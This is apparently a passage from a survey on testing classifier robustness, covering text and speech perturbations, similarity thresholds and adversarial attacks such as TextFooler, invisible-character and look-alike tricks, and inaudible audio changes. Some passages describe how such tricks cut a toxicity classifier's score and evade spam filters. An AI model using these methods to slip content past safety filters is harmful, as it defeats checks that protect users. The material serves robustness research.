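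$$s(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}.$$

For a string of $n$ bits, the number of single-bit changes that flip the label reaches its maximum, $n$, when the label depends on whether the number of 1s is even. For text, Hahn and colleagues look for non-overlapping groups of words where replacing any one group can change the label, and they give more weight to replacements that are likely in context. A language model proposed the replacements, and a second model labelled the results.

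In the positive review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", Hahn and colleagues found three places where a change could flip the label. Replacing "funny" with "bleak" is enough at one, and replacing "behavior" with "movies" is enough at another. Tasks that involve reasoning tend to be more sensitive. They found five such places in an example that asks whether a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple implies that he worked there. Because a model had labelled the changed texts, they also asked people to label a sample. Sensitivity computed from the human labels correlated strongly with the original estimates (0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for the reasoning task), so the flips were not merely model errors.

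Other texts are more redundant. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", any plausible replacement for one adjective leaves two others that praise the film, and the only change that flipped the label rewrote most of the sentence. But edit distance doesn't measure plausibility, so a budget of one word also allows adding "not" at the front. A long review that states its verdict several times may keep its label after any single edit, but the evaluator can't identify such reviews without the oracle, which the budget was supposed to replace.

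Even where a limit of one or two changed words preserves the correct label, it excludes most of the changes that should not affect a model's answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) observes that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Its method instead adds a whole sentence to the end of a passage, chosen so that it does not contradict the correct answer. This adds many words but leaves the correct label unchanged.

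Current models still fail on large label-preserving changes of this kind. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on logic questions in several equivalent wordings. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across all versions of a question in only 60.3% of cases, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5.4 and 96.9% for o4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on passive-voice rewordings and 72.4% on contrapositives, its lowest score. A contrapositive turns "if it rained, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it did not rain", which is logically equivalent but well outside any small edit budget.

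### Invariance failures in language models

To look for invariance failures in text, a tester has to change the correct label on purpose. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took ten datasets and had researchers who knew each one well make small edits that usually changed the right answer. Their formal definition includes a distance $d$, but they never chose one. They let the researchers judge what counted as a small edit. For most datasets, the editing took one to three minutes per example.

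BERT correctly labelled 93.8% of the film reviews in the original test set and 84.2% of the edited reviews, but it got both versions right in only 77.8% of cases. So for about 16% of the reviews, it labelled the original correctly and then gave the same answer after the correct label had flipped. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people to label. On DROP, which asks numerical questions about a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can only reveal failures, since nobody can label everything near a given text.

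Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, asked whether fixing sensitivity failures in text makes invariance failures worse, as it had for digits. They used two sentence-pair tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether two Quora questions ask the same thing (QQP). A synonym attack swaps words for near-synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. An antonym attack swaps one word for its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. For example, an antonym attack might replace "difference" with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?"

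The table gives attack success rates for BERT in percent. A2T is ordinary adversarial training, which takes altered texts that fool the model and adds them to its training data. SAFER swaps in random synonyms throughout training and can certify the result.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
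| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER reduced sensitivity failures (on synonyms) the most and raised invariance failures (on antonyms) on both tasks, with hardly any effect on ordinary accuracy. A2T was an exception, reducing the synonym rate without raising the antonym rate. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the antonym rate did rise by one or two points. Chen and colleagues also tested adding and removing negations, and found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. The trade-off in text therefore looks real for strong training against synonyms, but not inevitable. It does not strictly follow from the argument about budgets, because a list of synonyms should contain no words that change the label. Perhaps training makes the network's predictions depend less on individual words.

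The balanced method trains on both kinds of change. It compares the network's internal representations of the original text $x$, a version with synonyms $x_s$ and a version with an antonym $x_a$, and adds a penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big),$$

which disappears once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by a margin $m$. In effect the network learns a distance that is better aligned, and it learns it from examples of what keeps and what changes the label. This is what Lemma 4 would lead one to expect: the improvement comes from information about the task.

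The antonym rates are probably too high. Chen and colleagues assume that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct label, but they also give a counterexample. In "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the speaker suggests going out. An attack that searches for swaps that leave the model's prediction unchanged will tend to find swaps that leave the correct label unchanged too. The comparison between training methods is more trustworthy than any single rate.

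Invariance failures also occur in larger language models. In *LastingBench* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer in 40% of cases on one dataset when questions were rewritten to contradict the originals, although it could answer "I don't know". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examines models in which researchers had overwritten single facts. After an edit that made English the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

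Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six leading models of mid-2025 on 50 programming problems. They changed a decisive word in the description, such as "max" to "min", and ran the models' programs on the original problem's tests. In 46% of cases the program still passed, which means it solved the old problem instead of the new one. Models that reason at length before answering did no better.

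That figure could be too high or too low. A program that fails the old tests counts as having adapted, even if it solves neither problem, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the original problems. On the other hand, a language model chose the word changes, and the functions kept their original names. If a function is still called "maxProfit" but its description specifies the minimum, it isn't obvious whether a programmer should follow the name or the description. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with a neutral word, the share of programs that solved the old problem fell to 34%.

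## Choosing a distance and a threshold for text

An evaluator testing a text classifier on thousands of changes needs a quick way to decide which ones to allow. Most researchers pick a distance or a similarity score, set a threshold, and treat every change within it as harmless, even though no fixed distance tracks whether a change alters the correct label.

The table compares four versions of the review "the plot is good" with the original. Two columns count edits, and a third gives the share of neighbouring word pairs in the changed review that also occur in the original. The last column gives the cosine similarity of two vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network called a sentence encoder produces, one for each sentence. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they point further apart. The cosines in the table come from published examples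 of similar changes to other sentences.

| Changed review | Correct label | Character edits | Word edits | Shared word pairs | Cosine in a published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plott is good | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 | at least 0.98 |
| the plot is not good | negative | 4 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.98 |
| the plot is great | positive | 4 | 1 | 2 of 3 | at least 0.98 |
| I enjoyed how the story unfolds | positive | 24 | 6 | 0 of 5 | 0.96 |

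The entries "at least 0.98" are for two swaps, "film" to "films" and "clever bits" to "clever traits", which Morris and colleagues found with a filter set to that value. The other two entries come from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), where adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. The paraphrase in the table would probably score lower, because it is a much bigger change than adding two words.

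A useful distance would put the negated review farthest from the original. None of these measures does.

### Counting edits and shared words

A limit on character edits suits a test of typing errors, since most typos cost one or two edits. But the number of edits has little to do with how much the meaning changes. Turning "good" into "bad" takes three edits, fewer than the four needed to turn it into "great". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose market share grew by 2% or by 20%, which differ by one character.

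The same limit excludes nearly every paraphrase. *PTEB* (2025), a method for testing text software on reworded inputs, used three language models to paraphrase sentences. A model judge rated the paraphrases between 4.26 and 4.44 out of 5 for similarity of meaning to the originals. Their average edit distance from the originals was 0.55 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical, so any small limit on edit distance would have excluded them.

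Counting replaced words treats all replacements alike. Replacing "good" with "great", "bad" or "purple" counts as one edit, and so does inserting "not". Limiting the number of changed words keeps most of a text intact, which makes the change harder to notice, but the evaluator needs another filter to decide which words may replace which.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ neighbouring words. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in another, usually for runs of one to four words, and combines the shares into one number. Including longer runs makes the score only slightly sensitive to word order. "The man bit the dog" shares three of its four word pairs with "the dog bit the man", while "the plot is great" shares two of its three with "the plot is good". A typo in the middle of a sentence changes two pairs, so the harmless "plott"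 scores below the negation. Morris and colleagues report that n-gram scores take little compute but agree less well with human judgement than sentence encoders do.

### Strings that look the same

Edit distance compares character codes, so it counts differences that a reader can't see on a screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) includes a string that looks like "123" but has 97 invisible characters after the 3. Its edit distance from an ordinary "123" is 97, although no reader could tell them apart.

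They describe four ways to change the codes without changing the appearance, and measure the budget by the number of injections. One injection can mean one new code or ten:

| Technique | How it works | Codes per injection |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | insert a character with no width | 1 |
| Look-alikes | replace a letter, such as Latin "a" with Cyrillic "а" | 1 |
| Deletions | insert a letter followed by a backspace | 2 |
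| Reordering | store characters in another order, with control codes that restore the display | 10 |

A single injection significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. In one example, a classifier's toxicity estimate for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Google Translate rendered "paypal", written with a Cyrillic "а", as the Russian word for "father".

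The reader sees the same text, so the evaluator can keep the original label, as with invisible changes to an image. The natural distance here is between pictures of the displayed text, and Boucher and colleagues suggest limiting the pixel difference as one way to define it.

Whether an output is an error still depends on the oracle. In another of their examples, a sentence displays as "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321 with a control code in front. A translation model gave the account number as 4321. That is an error if the oracle is a person reading the screen, but not if it is a payment program that reads the stored digits, which would also find 4321.

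Developers can prevent many of these failures by removing invisible characters and replacing look-alikes before the text reaches the model. Such a test therefore mostly checks whether they have done so, and some have not. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) used invisible characters and look-alikes against spam filters for text messages. Both survived transmission and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

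An evaluator can also allow small visible differences. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with visually similar ones, which affected people mildly or not at all but substantially reduced the performance of the best models of the time.

### Comparing vectors

Word vectors come from software that processes a large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. The usual way to compare two of them is

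$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ both have length 1, then $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$. Requiring a cosine of at least $\tau$ is therefore the same as requiring a distance of at most $\sqrt{2-2\tau}$. A threshold of 0.5 allows distances up to 1, and a threshold of 0.9 allows distances up to about 0.45.

Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear next to the same words, so ordinary word vectors place them close together. Many attacks instead use counter-fitted vectors, which are finished vectors adjusted to move synonyms together and opposites apart. This deals with most opposites, but a word with several meanings still has only one vector. Distance between word vectors also applies only when one word replaces another. The misspelling "plott" has no vector, an inserted "not" has no original word to be compared with, and a paraphrase can't be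 compared word by word if its words no longer line up with the original. In the table, this distance covers only the change from "good" to "great".

A sentence encoder $e$ produces one vector for the whole text, which allows a comparison of any two sentences. The filter accepts a changed text $x'$ if

$$\cos\big(e(x),e(x')\big)\ge\tau.$$

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that such a filter should reject when the meaning must stay the same, including attaching an adjective to a different noun, swapping who does what to whom, and changing what a negation covers. These edits all leave most words in place, so a vector that mainly reflects the words will hardly change.

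Learned scores such as BERTScore compare texts word by word. BERTScore uses BERT to give each word a vector that depends on its context. For each word of the original, it finds the most similar word in the changed text, then averages these similarities to get the recall $R$. It does the same for each word of the changed text to get the precision $P$, and combines the two as $F=2PR/(P+R)$.

The negated review can score high even though it reverses the meaning. Suppose for simplicity that the vectors did not depend on context. All four words of "the plot is good" have an exact match in "the plot is not good", so $R=1$. Four of the five words match in the other direction, so $P$ is at least 0.8 unless "not" has a negative similarity to every other word. $F$ is then at least 0.89. The paraphrase has only "the" as an exact match, so its score depends on how close the vectors are for words like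 "enjoyed" and "good". Context lowers the negated review's score, but apparently not by enough. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Anschütz and colleagues that evaluation scores learned from language models were insensitive to negation.

### Setting the threshold by asking readers

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with their neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space until the classifier makes a mistake. They used Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to illustrate the four conditions they set for a change.

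| Condition | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Keep the meaning | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Introduce no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Keep most of the characters | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with other words garbled too |
| Arouse no suspicion | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

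For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 changes that had fooled a classifier. Ten people rated whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed requiring an average rating of at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler turned, for example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, which encourages high ratings for any pair that shares most of its words.

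The changes did poorly on other conditions too. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People asked to tell altered film reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then set new thresholds to match human judgement. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosines between the word vectors. Based on this, they raised the minimum cosine for words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated changes at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 from each threshold. They chose 0.98, where the judges on average agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Their version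 of TextFooler, TFAdjusted, applies both thresholds and rejects any change in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

The next table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
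|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. On MR, dropping the word threshold raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while dropping the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and dropping the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

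Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The lower success rate alone doesn't establish this, because a stricter threshold rejects valid changes as well as invalid ones. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. Most readers would probably give both versions the same label, yet TFAdjusted found no successful change for that review. To tell how much rejecting valid changes lowers the success rate, someone would have to count how many each threshold rejects.

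Individual changes can also alter the meaning even when the average rating is 4. The judges often disagreed. At the chosen threshold, an average of 5.6 of the ten judges picked the most common answer.

The thresholds also explain some differences between published attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its limits were looser. Under TFAdjusted's conditions, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better on MR, with 12.0% against 10.6%. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list sentence thresholds between 0.7 and 0.98 for attacks of this kind. Some attacks compare whole texts, and others compare only the 15 words around the latest swap. BAE compares each version with the previous one instead of the original, so several small steps can add up to a large change.

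How strict a threshold is also depends on the encoder, so 0.98 may be strict under one and lax under another. Published accounts can disagree about which encoder was used. For TFAdjusted, Chiang and Lee list the Universal Sentence Encoder, whereas Morris and colleagues describe setting the 0.98 threshold with a version of BERT trained to judge similarity.

### What the filters let through

Chiang and Lee checked the words that attacks swap in. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a suitable synonym for "recommend". PWWS doesn't distinguish between senses, so it may choose "urge", which is a synonym only in the sense of pushing for something.

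PWWS swapped 26,600 words in news texts to fool a BERT classifier. It used a synonym in the right sense for 20.2% of them and a synonym in a wrong sense for 75.4%. (The paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same number of words.) Software judged which sense of each word was intended, and WordNet distinguishes senses finely, so some of the "wrong" synonyms probably fit. Even with a fairly large error, though, wrong-sense swaps would still outnumber right-sense ones.

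Other ways of proposing words produced even fewer synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the word. Nobody rated these words, and some may be acceptable, but TextFooler's replacements in the news texts included "Malaysia" for "Singapore".

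An attack that proposes bad replacements can still work if its filters reject them. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on the cosine of counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. They measured separation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when separation is perfect. They give 0.5 as the value for guessing, which is correct if the synonyms and the bad replacements are equally common.

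| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The threshold excludes unrelated words and also opposites, which counter-fitting is designed to push apart. It does little to exclude words that match the wrong sense of the original. Raising it favours other forms of the same word, such as "voted" for "vote", because these tend to score higher than real synonyms.

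Chiang and Lee next replaced between one and ten words per text with words of a single kind and measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered sentence vectors. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms that fit the word's sense in context. Random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Two encoders with extra training on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but at least one of them still did not distinguish synonyms for the right sense from synonyms for the wrong sense very well.

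The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most of the errors in a test on 1,039 news texts. It had found nothing wrong in the original texts. After an average of 4.37 verbs per text were changed to an incorrect form, it reported 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's perfect grammar score therefore means only that LanguageTool found no new errors.

TFAdjusted's high word threshold favours other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool often misses the grammatical errors these introduce, so the search produced phrases such as "turmoil in world oil marketed". A reader would still recognise this as business news, so the change is valid if the test only requires the label to stay the same, but not if it also requires correct grammar.

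### Embedding models from 2025 and 2026

The attacks above targeted BERT and other older classifiers, and the filters used encoders from the same period. Encoders, now usually called embedding models, have improved since. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested them on a benchmark of negations, opposites and combinations of the two, where guessing scores 33.33%. Older models averaged 33.32% and newer ones 58.64%. The newer models still pick the wrong sentence about two times in five, so a filter that relies on one can't replace an oracle.

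Changed numbers remain difficult. Deng and colleagues gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the correct answer was nearer to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for any model and number format was 74.2%. This task is harder than noticing a changed number because the model must also recognize that 20 is greater than 15. The results therefore do not directly measure how close two sentences with different numbers are.

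*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models place a statement nearer to one with the same meaning than to one with a different meaning. The differences in meaning concerned relations between categories, such as which class contains another. When the statement with a different meaning shared almost all its wording with the original, the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was right in 57.2% of cases. A version more than ten times larger scored 56.4%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 15.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so text-embedding-3-large usually placed the original nearer to the statement with a different meaning because their wording was similar.

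Frias tried to separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by rewriting nearly everything. In his texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. (For "the plot is good", the negation shares 80% and the paraphrase 11%.) He measured how often a pair with the same meaning got a higher similarity score than a pair with opposite meanings, where 0.5 is chance. When the texts followed this natural pattern, the reversal almost always scored as more similar to the original than the restatement did. The rate was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of model setup and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest.

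He then built a set in which both kinds of pair had the same overlap in wording. The nine setups scored between 0.440 and 0.815. When he compared only complete reversals with paraphrases at high overlap, the best two reached 0.79 to 0.90. Some current models therefore represent the difference, while others hardly do. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that only some models could separate sentences with the same meaning from negated ones.

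Even the strong models had no single threshold that worked for all pairs. The best threshold for pairs with similar wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best threshold for pairs with different wording. An evaluator who allows only single-word swaps might therefore find a workable threshold with a carefully chosen model, but could not use the same threshold for paraphrases.

Frias also audited a working system meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The system accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity above 0.60. All 56 changes of meaning in his test scored at least 0.832, so it caught none of them. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The scores were more misleading when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than they were for negation.

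The study is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap. It has one author and one annotator, and a language model generated the texts. The exact figures may not carry over to film reviews or news, but the direction of the results agrees with the other tests.

He fitted a rule that used both the cosine and the overlap in wording. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless changes) was 0.750 on one set of texts, but only 0.533, close to chance, on texts from a separate writing session. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 using particular encoders and kinds of text, so an evaluator who borrows them should check them again with readers on the new material.

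Raising the threshold as a precaution can make the test too easy. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded questions for medical models that interpret images, requires its paraphrases to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to the original questions. Rewordings that involve negation are the least similar to the originals on average and change the models' answers most often, in 39.4% of cases. A stricter threshold would exclude more of these rewordings, so the models would look more consistent without having improved.

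## Choosing a distance for speech

If a tester changes a speech recording by too little for people to hear, the original label still applies, as with images, and the tester doesn't need to consult the oracle. (For transcription, the label is the words a listener would write down.) But the tester needs a formula for what people can hear, and the available formulas are unreliable. Limiting tests to inaudible changes also excludes many that matter in practice, such as street noise or a different accent.

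### How a computer stores speech

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Each measurement is a sample, and the samples in order form the waveform. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a common format with 16,000 samples per second, each stored as a 16-bit number from -32,768 to 32,767.

Speech recognisers usually turn the waveform into a spectrogram first. They cut the waveform into short windows, called frames, and use a Fourier transform to compute how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner tested, uses 50 frames per second.

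### Comparing sample by sample

The closest counterpart to the usual pixel distance is the largest change to any sample. Carlini and Wagner express it in decibels (dB), relative to the loudest sample of the original recording $x$:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, and every 20 dB corresponds to a factor of 10. They altered recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed a different sentence of their choosing. The average distortion was -31 dB, which means the largest change was about 2.8% of the loudest sample. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from -45 to -15 dB, or from 0.6% to 18%.

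This measure depends on one sample of the change and one sample of the recording. It is the same whether the change lasts a millisecond or the whole recording, and whether it occurs during a loud vowel or a pause.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses all the samples. With $P$ as the average of the squared samples,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P(x)}{P(\delta)}.$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means less noise relative to the speech. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

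The SNR can be badly wrong about what people hear. Take a steady tone of 500 Hz, sampled at 16,000 Hz, so that one cycle lasts 32 samples. Delay it by 16 samples, which is one millisecond. Every peak now falls where there was a trough, so the delayed tone is $x'=-x$ and the change is $\delta=x'-x=-2x$. Doubling the samples quadruples the power, so

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\tfrac14\approx-6\text{ dB}.$$

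By this measure the "noise" is four times as powerful as the tone, although the two recordings sound the same. The largest-sample measure also gives a distortion of +6 dB.

### Masking thresholds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 files are small partly because the format discards sounds that people would not hear anyway. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, and Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking to decide where a recording can change without listeners noticing. Qin and colleagues compute the threshold as follows:

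1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the level at each frequency in decibels, scaled so that the strongest is at 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark, a unit of frequency based on human hearing.
3. For each masker, estimate how loud a sound at each neighbouring frequency has to be before people notice it.
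4. Combine these estimates with the limit of hearing in silence to get a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$.

If $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the change on the same scale, the audible part of the change in one window is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\},$$

where $K$ is the number of frequencies. A value of 0 means that, according to the model of hearing, nobody will notice the change.

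This formula is not a metric, because many different recordings are at distance 0 from the original, and swapping the two recordings changes the result, since the threshold comes from only one of them. It also fails on the delayed tone, where the change is a 500 Hz tone 6 dB louder than the original, far above the threshold. The formula treats every change as a sound added to the recording, which describes noise well but not a delay.

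For added noise, masking is still a better guide than the SNR. Schönherr and colleagues altered recordings with the change allowed to exceed the hearing threshold by at most 0, 20 or 40 dB, or with no threshold applied. The 20 dB setting had the best SNR, at 21.76 dB, compared with 19.38 dB for the 0 dB setting. Listeners rated the 0 dB setting slightly higher on average, although the difference in ratings was not significant. Schönherr and colleagues also note that the SNR does not measure perceptible noise.

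### Time warping

People say the same sentence at different speeds, so a useful distance should tolerate some stretching. Dynamic time warping lets one moment in a recording match several moments in another. It fills in a table much like the one for edit distance:

$$W(i,j)=|a_i-b_j|+\min\{W(i-1,j),\;W(i,j-1),\;W(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The table starts from $W(0,0)=0$, and the other border cells are infinite. For spectrograms, a distance between two frames replaces $|a_i-b_j|$. Using frames also reduces computation, because the table for two one-second recordings needs 2,500 cells at 50 frames per second, compared with 256 million if it compares samples.

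Time warping handles the delayed tone well because it matches each sample with the one 16 places later, so only the half cycles at the two ends add to the distance. For a one-second tone, the distance is roughly a thousandth of what it would be without warping.

However, time warping breaks the triangle inequality. Take three very short sequences, $A=(0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(1,1,1)$.

| Pair | Best match | Cost |
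|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | the 0 in $A$ matches both 0 and 1 | 1 |
| $B$ and $C$ | the 0 in $B$ matches the first 1, and the 1 in $B$ matches the rest | 1 |
| $A$ and $C$ | the 0 in $A$ matches all three 1s | 3 |

The triangle inequality would allow at most 2 for the last pair. If $C$ contained a hundred 1s, the distances would be 1, 1 and 100. Two small changes in a row can therefore produce a result far from the original, which can't happen with edit distance.

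Unlimited warping also ignores differences that matter. The sequences (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are at distance 0, so holding a sound for longer adds nothing to the distance. But the Finnish words "tuli" (fire) and "tuuli" (wind) differ mainly in how long the speaker holds the first vowel. Limiting how far the match may stretch helps, but the right limit depends on the language.

### Scores that predict listeners' ratings

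Telephone engineers have long asked people to rate the quality of speech and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts this score by using signal processing to compare a processed recording with the original. DNSMOS predicts it with a neural network and does not need the original.

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) applied both scores to the same altered recordings in *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark for speech recognition. They rescaled the results to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher values meaning worse quality.

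| Change | PESQ | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| slowed to 0.875 times normal speed | 85.7 | 17.6 |
| pitch raised by a quarter of an octave | 85.7 | 32.2 |
| synthetic voice reading the same words | 83.4 | 15.7 |
| another person talking, 0 dB SNR | 81.4 | 39.4 |
| white noise, 0 dB SNR | 86.1 | 117.3 |

PESQ rates slightly slower speech about as badly as speech with equally loud white noise over it. Slowing the recording further, to half speed, barely changes the score (86.2). This is probably because PESQ can correct for a fixed delay, but a recording at another speed drifts steadily away from the original. DNSMOS clearly separates slowed speech from noisy speech, but it gives a good score to any clean-sounding speech, even if the words are different, so it cannot replace a distance from the original.

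Learned scores also have the weaknesses of other neural networks. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes small changes to recordings that shifted such a model's predictions. Training on altered recordings reduced the shift by more than half.

High audio quality does not guarantee accurate speech recognition, either. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) reports a PESQ quality score of 4.12, close to the top of the scale, for adversarially altered recordings. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 38.46% on them. Compressing the recordings to MP3 lowered the PESQ score to 1.50, but it also lowered Whisper's error rate to 19.59%. For another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, the same compression raised the error rate from 10.06% to 17.51%.

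### Learned distances

Another approach is to train a network on people's judgements of how similar two recordings are, and then compare the network's internal representations $\phi$:

$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_1.$$

*FoolHD* (2020), on attacks against speaker identification, used a distance of this kind called JND ("just noticeable difference"). It ranged from 0 for identical recordings to about 5 for a recording compared with random noise. The formula guarantees symmetry and the triangle inequality, which time warping lacks. How well the distance matches hearing depends on the training data, so a network trained only on people's judgments of noise may do poorly on a change of speed.

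Collecting the judgements takes a lot of work. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of music clips covering six types of adversarial change, with at least five ratings per pair. Based on a comparison with existing measures, the paper argues for a new model trained on such ratings. Its results concern music, so speech would need a separate study.

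### What listeners heard

Carlini and Wagner described their changes as nearly inaudible. Qin and colleagues tested this and compared Carlini and Wagner's method with their own, which keeps the change below the masking threshold. The 80 listeners were recruited online, wore headphones and could replay the clips.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered clips | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
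| heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
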